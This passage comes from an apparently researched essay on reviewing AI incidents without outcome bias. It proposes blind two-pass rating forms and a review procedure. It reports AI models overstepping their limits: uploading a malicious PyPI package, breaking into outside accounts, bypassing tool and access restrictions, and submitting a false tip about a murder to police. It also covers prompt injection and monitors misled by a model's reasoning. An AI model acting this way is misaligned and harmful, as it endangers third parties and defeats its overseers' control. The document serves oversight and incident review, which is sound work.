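A form with two passes keeps the first judgment free of the result and still lets developers learn from what happened. For the update agent, it could work like this:

1. The rater sees the request, everything the agent knew, and the action it proposed. She estimates the chance of harm and rates the action, or chooses "can't judge".
2. The software locks these answers.
3. The rater sees the result and the later log.
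4. She rates the action again. If her rating has changed, she names the fact that changed it and the step it concerns, and marks whether it is something the agent knew or did, or only how things turned out.
5. The software stores both ratings, with their times and reasons.

The lock matters because raters may not notice if someone changes their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people giving feedback on AI answers did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. It also recommends having raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. *HINT-SD* (2026) provides some support for asking for the step, since it found that feedback on failed runs helped agents more when it came at the relevant step than at the start.

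Researchers have tried asking for two ratings. Liang and colleagues' 200 participants rated the chatbot, learned the result and rated it again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, did the same in everyday use with a browser extension that asked for a second rating when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 chatbot conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of those 71 cases and rose in 8 (p = .045). No other measure changed significantly. With eight people and several measures tested, this is only weak evidence that trust tends to fall.

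The participants' explanations show why the form should ask for a reason for the rating. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. That is a good reason to lower the rating, unlike bad luck, because the answer was wrong when the chatbot gave it.

Developers could use the first rating for training and the second as a check. If the second rating is lower because the agent concealed something, they can add the missing fact to the file and ask a new rater to judge it blind. If it is lower only because the update failed, they can keep the first rating and record the failure in their risk statistics. Training directly on the second rating could bring back the hidden strategies that Farquhar and colleagues found when approval depended on results. This proposal follows from their experiment and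 Liang and colleagues', but it still needs to be tested directly.

The average change between the two ratings can also indicate that developers' files leave something out. In Liang and colleagues' study, ratings fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings and rose by 0.02 for the other. But the change is a poor measure of outcome bias because raters may stick to their first answer. Developers would still need separate groups of raters to measure that bias. Draws, Rieger and colleagues point out in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that such biases go unnoticed in practice unless someone looks for them.

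A second pass of 30 seconds per item would add 83 hours of rating for 10,000 items and cost about £1,070 at the rate Beck and colleagues paid. Developers could save most of that by running the second pass on a random tenth of the items and on every serious failure. They should draw the random tenth before anyone knows the results, and give the extra failures less weight when they calculate averages.

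## Reviewing AI incidents

Reviewers of an AI incident have to decide whether the behavior was acceptable, find the cause and arrange a repair. They should judge the behavior without knowing the outcome, but they need to know what happened to find the cause and repair the damage. Hiding the outcome matters even when nobody was harmed, because reviewers can excuse a bad action that turned out harmless as easily as they can condemn a sound one that led to harm.

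### What a review has to produce

A verdict on a decision should depend on what the decision-maker knew at the time, but an AI system and the people who run it often know different things. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Reviewers have to judge whether Claude should have recognized from the responses it got that these systems were real, and how carefully the people who ran the tests had checked the connection. They therefore need to rate Claude and those people separately, from separate files.

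Investigators look for the cause of an incident by working backward from the outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into three groups. System factors include training, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Suppose text planted on a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger. An investigator has to know about the leak before she can trace it to the page and then to a filter that failed to screen the agent's inputs. She also needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools.

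Investigators who know the outcome can still settle too quickly on an explanation. With AI agents, they can test that explanation in an unusual way, by rerunning the model from a chosen point in the record. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets relying on what the model wrote about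 its own beliefs. It could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning in the model's training.

Reruns can also test a fix. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to computing resources that belonged to other employees, and failed. The "low severity" rating could reflect what the model attempted or the fact that it failed, so a review form should include a separate question about each.

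### What developers have published about their reviews

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behavior: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction on data protected by a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers the behaviors much less severe than the earlier security incidents. Both judgments may be right, but a reviewer who knows the impact was minimal may rate the behavior as milder for that reason. Only a separate rating by people who don't know the outcome could show whether this happened.

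OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and covers incident response and disclosure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents.

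It is unclear from these descriptions whether either company has reviewers judge an action before they learn its result. A company could do this without disclosing it. The framework of Ezell and colleagues covers what investigators need to see, and it would work whether they judge the action before or after learning the result.

Anthropic has tried a related kind of blinding. Its researchers showed individual tool results from the PyPI incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to read the results as signs of a real system. The same assessment reports that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An agent's own account can therefore mislead a reviewer, much as an outcome can. It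 would make sense to first show reviewers the agent's actions and the responses it received, then its reasoning, and finally the outcome.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages described a killing and had a form for people with information.

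Novaknown's blog post *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the tip that the model sent to police. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and added a street name from the page. It left the name and contact fields blank. Its instructions had prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting "anything destructive". The police system marked the tip as spam, and no one read it.

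A coordinator could prepare the case for reviewers like this:

| In the blind file | Held back until reviewers have recorded their ratings |
| --- | --- |
| The task and the list of forbidden actions | The spam marking, and the fact that nobody read the tip |
| The page and form as the model received them | Anything the website returned after the submission |
| The model's steps up to and including the submission | When and how Anthropic found the tip |
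| The text of the tip and the blank fields | The police statement and the news coverage |
| What the testing team knew about the pages the model might visit | Anthropic's explanation and the changes it made |

The submission belongs in the file because it is the action under review, whereas what happened to the tip afterwards is the outcome. Anthropic's explanation, that the model "appears to have only been producing example content", may well be correct, but Anthropic arrived at this interpretation after the event. Reviewers should judge from the transcript whether it fits.

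They would rate both the model's decision to submit an invented sighting and the testing team's decision to let a model act on live pages with that list of rules. Novaknown reads the list as permitting the tip because the list didn't rule out submitting forms. A reviewer could reasonably answer that a false witness statement in a murder case is destructive. The incident is a good test of how the model should interpret a vague rule. If the reviewer concludes that the rule was too vague, that counts against the team but doesn't necessarily clear the model.

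The coordinator would group this file with other runs of the same task in which the model came across a form, including some in which it stopped before submitting. The forms need to be about equally sensitive. If the other nine files concern newsletter sign-ups, reviewers will pick out the murder tip immediately. Complaints to a food inspector or reports to a missing-persons page would be closer matches, if the logs contain any. Because this case ended harmlessly, the set should also include some that caused real trouble, so that reviewers can't infer a case's result from its inclusion.

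Similar results can also follow from different mistakes. In a related test that Novaknown describes, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. It was trying to follow the instruction but misunderstood how the website worked, whereas the model in Philadelphia submitted its form as part of the task. Reviewers who compare only the results could easily miss this difference.

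The reviewers would also answer a question about probability, such as "Out of 100 anonymous tips like this one, how many would lead the police to spend time on them?" The question covers the whole class of tips because reviewers would find it hard to imagine what would happen to a single one. Someone who knows how police departments handle tips, but doesn't know what happened to this one, could supply an independent estimate. If the answer is 20, a single tip would probably do no harm, but ten tips would have an 89% chance of wasting police time at least once. A developer that runs the same task thousands of times needs to know the second figure.

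Then the coordinator discloses the outcome. If a reviewer gave the model's decision 2 out of 10, learning that the spam filter caught the tip doesn't justify raising the score to 5, because the model had no way to predict that. A newly found log would justify a higher score if it showed that the model had good evidence that the site was a test copy.

The police do, however, learn something about their filter. If they had thought it equally likely that the filter catches 20% or 80% of such tips, one catch should raise their estimate of the chance that it will catch the next tip from 50% to 68%. That could help them decide how to protect the website.

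When an incident is disclosed, people also judge the model's decision while considering its cause and repair. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This description fits the evasion of tool limits better than the murder tip, where the model seems to have met no obstacle. Anthropic also thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which it could do without first rating the model's decision.

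### When a good ending is luck

Novaknown objects to the word "minimal", arguing that the impact was small only because a police spam filter worked. If a detective had read the tip and questioned somebody because of it, the model would have made the same decision. The Dutch physicians in Plaum and colleagues' study made a similar mistake in the chest pain case, where approval of poor care tripled when they heard that the patient had done well.

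Rerunning a model from points in an incident's transcript gives direct evidence of whether the outcome depended on luck. In one of the security incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into other organizations' accounts, eventually realized that its surroundings were real, and stopped. When researchers did this, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that its restraint "may have been a lucky outcome". A reviewer who saw only the original transcript might have given the model credit for restraint.

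Reviewers can rerun an AI agent from the same decision point many times, which is almost never possible with a human. This lets them judge what the agent tends to do as well as what it did once. Fifty reruns are enough for a rough estimate. If the agent continues in 30 of them, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

The reruns have to take place in an isolated copy, since rerunning the Philadelphia task on the live website would send the police more false tips. But a model may behave differently in a copy. When Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their behavior implies for real systems.

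### Which cases get a review

Many organizations would never have reviewed the Philadelphia tip, because nobody had complained about it. The police didn't know about it, and Anthropic found it on September 28 only because it had started reviewing old test transcripts in July. An organization that opens a review only when somebody reports harm is selecting cases by their outcome, and it misses the same behavior whenever it ends well.

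The usual definitions encourage this. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, which defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The false tip was arguably a hazard on July 18 and would have become an incident if the police had acted on it. Ezell and colleagues also intend their framework to cover hazards, and note that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect both near misses and accidents.

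Suppose a developer's agent submits a form it shouldn't in 200 of 10,000 runs, and 5% of those submissions lead to a complaint. If only complaints trigger a review, the developer sees 10 cases and misses 190. It also can't easily tell whether a fix works. A fix that halves the improper submissions should reduce complaints from about 10 to 5, but with such small numbers, complaints would stay level or rise about one time in eight.

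Sampling works much better if the developer selects cases by something that happens before the outcome. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs submit any form, a random sample of 300 of them will contain about 60 improper submissions. If the repair leaves 100 improper submissions among 900, a sample of the same size will contain about 33, and the developer is very unlikely to miss a drop that large by chance.

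After the security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed a set in which Claude did have access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Internet access is a good trigger for review because it shows that a model had the opportunity to do harm, whatever happened next. The wider search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Less severe cases are also worth sampling, since some may be reckless actions that happened to fail.

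Developers already have other sources of near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent test transcripts for such cases. The search found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The paper also describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs. Blocked attempts are especially easy to review blind because the action never took effect, so there is little outcome to hide. The coordinator may still want to remove the note that the classifier blocked the attempt.

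Comparison runs matter even when the harm is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model acted outside the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Reviewers who read only those nine transcripts might blame a feature that is just as common in the other 34. They also couldn't tell whether the model sometimes attempted the same thing and failed.

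### Estimates made in advance, and the key to the redactions

Before a test begins, the team could write down who outside the company the task might affect, how likely that is, and why. For the random-page task, the team might have written that some pages would contain forms that real people read. A reviewer could then check whether the team had considered the risk and whether its reasons were sound, without relying on anyone's memory. If the team didn't mention forms in the log, that shows it overlooked them rather than accepted the risk.

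An agent can also log its own estimates, but the PyPI incident is a reason for caution. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. A log entry is good evidence of what the agent wrote and when, but weaker evidence of what it believed, so reviewers should compare the entry with the responses the agent had received by then.

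When outside evaluators take part, someone has to keep the complete file and a list of what was removed from the blind version. A developer that prepares the blind file itself could remove an embarrassing fact and call it part of the outcome, so it would be safer for the evaluators to appoint a coordinator who receives everything, prepares the files and gives no rating. The developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the complete record at the start, so that anyone can later check that nobody altered it. After submitting their ratings, the reviewers get the complete file and the list of removals.

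This requires broad access. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, transcripts from outside the period of the security incidents and permission to hear confidential information from employees. A coordinator with that access could choose comparison runs without relying on the developer to select them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups and includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. A similar dispute protocol could settle disagreements about whether a passage reveals the outcome.

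Developers also redact files to protect secrets, and the coordinator should mark those redactions differently from the ones that hide the outcome. Passages that reveal the outcome go back into the file after the first rating, but trade secrets may have to stay out. If both kinds of redaction look the same, reviewers can't tell whether they have seen everything relevant.

The AISI case needs a coordinator from a third organization. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice, and Anthropic had trained the model. Reviewers would have to rate decisions by both, so neither should prepare the file.

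### A procedure

An organization could combine these steps as follows:

1. A response team that knows the outcome stops the activity, limits the damage and tells the people affected.
2. A coordinator secures the complete record, prepares blind files on the agent's decision and the operators' decisions, and adds comparison runs.
3. At least two reviewers, working separately, estimate the chance of harm and rate each decision. They see the agent's reasoning only after they have recorded a first view of its actions.
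4. Meanwhile, investigators with the complete record look for the cause and test their explanations with reruns.
5. The coordinator discloses the outcome. Reviewers may change a rating only if they name the new fact that justifies it, and both ratings stay in the record, as on the two-pass form for feedback.
6. The organization tests its repair with replays and a fresh random sample of runs, and doesn't wait to see whether complaints stop.

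Language-model judges could do much of the reading in step 3, with a fresh call for each judge. In serious cases, people should also rate the files, because the judges may have the same faults as the model under review.

### Delay, publicity and urgency

Blind review doesn't have to slow the response to an emergency, because the response team starts work at once and the reviewers aren't on it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic stopped the testing process on September 28, the day it found the tip, but didn't tell the police until October 7. It says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the overall delay of more than two months "unacceptable". They needed the tip's text and date to find it in their records, which a company can send before it has reached a verdict or found a cause.

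The verdict will take longer, since somebody has to prepare the files. A quick public account may also need revising. Anthropic had to change its July explanation of the security incidents after about six weeks. A company can immediately announce what happened and say that the verdict will follow.

Blinding is harder once an incident is in the news. Anthropic had eleven days between finding the tip and publishing its report, which is long enough to collect ratings from employees who hadn't heard about it. After publication, the coordinator could look for people who haven't followed the story, or use a model trained before the incident. Reviewers should say at the end whether they recognized the case, so that the coordinator can analyze the ratings of those who did separately. If too few reviewers are unaware of the incident, the coordinator can fall back on an independent estimate of the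 probability of harm and a written counter-explanation. These reduce bias less completely, but they can be used with reviewers who already know the outcome.

Reviewers who don't know that anyone was hurt may also take less care. The coordinator can tell them truthfully that some cases in the set had serious consequences, without revealing which. Clarkson, Emby and Watt reduced the outcome effect with instructions that stressed the seriousness of an evaluation, so urgency doesn't have to come from the outcome of the case under review.

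Blind reviewers can't respond to the people affected. The Philadelphia police wrote about "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and a rating of 2 out of 10 is not a response to them. The response team has to reply, with full knowledge of what happened. It can apologize for a false tip whether or not the reviewers later find that the model or the testing team made a poor decision given the information available at the time.
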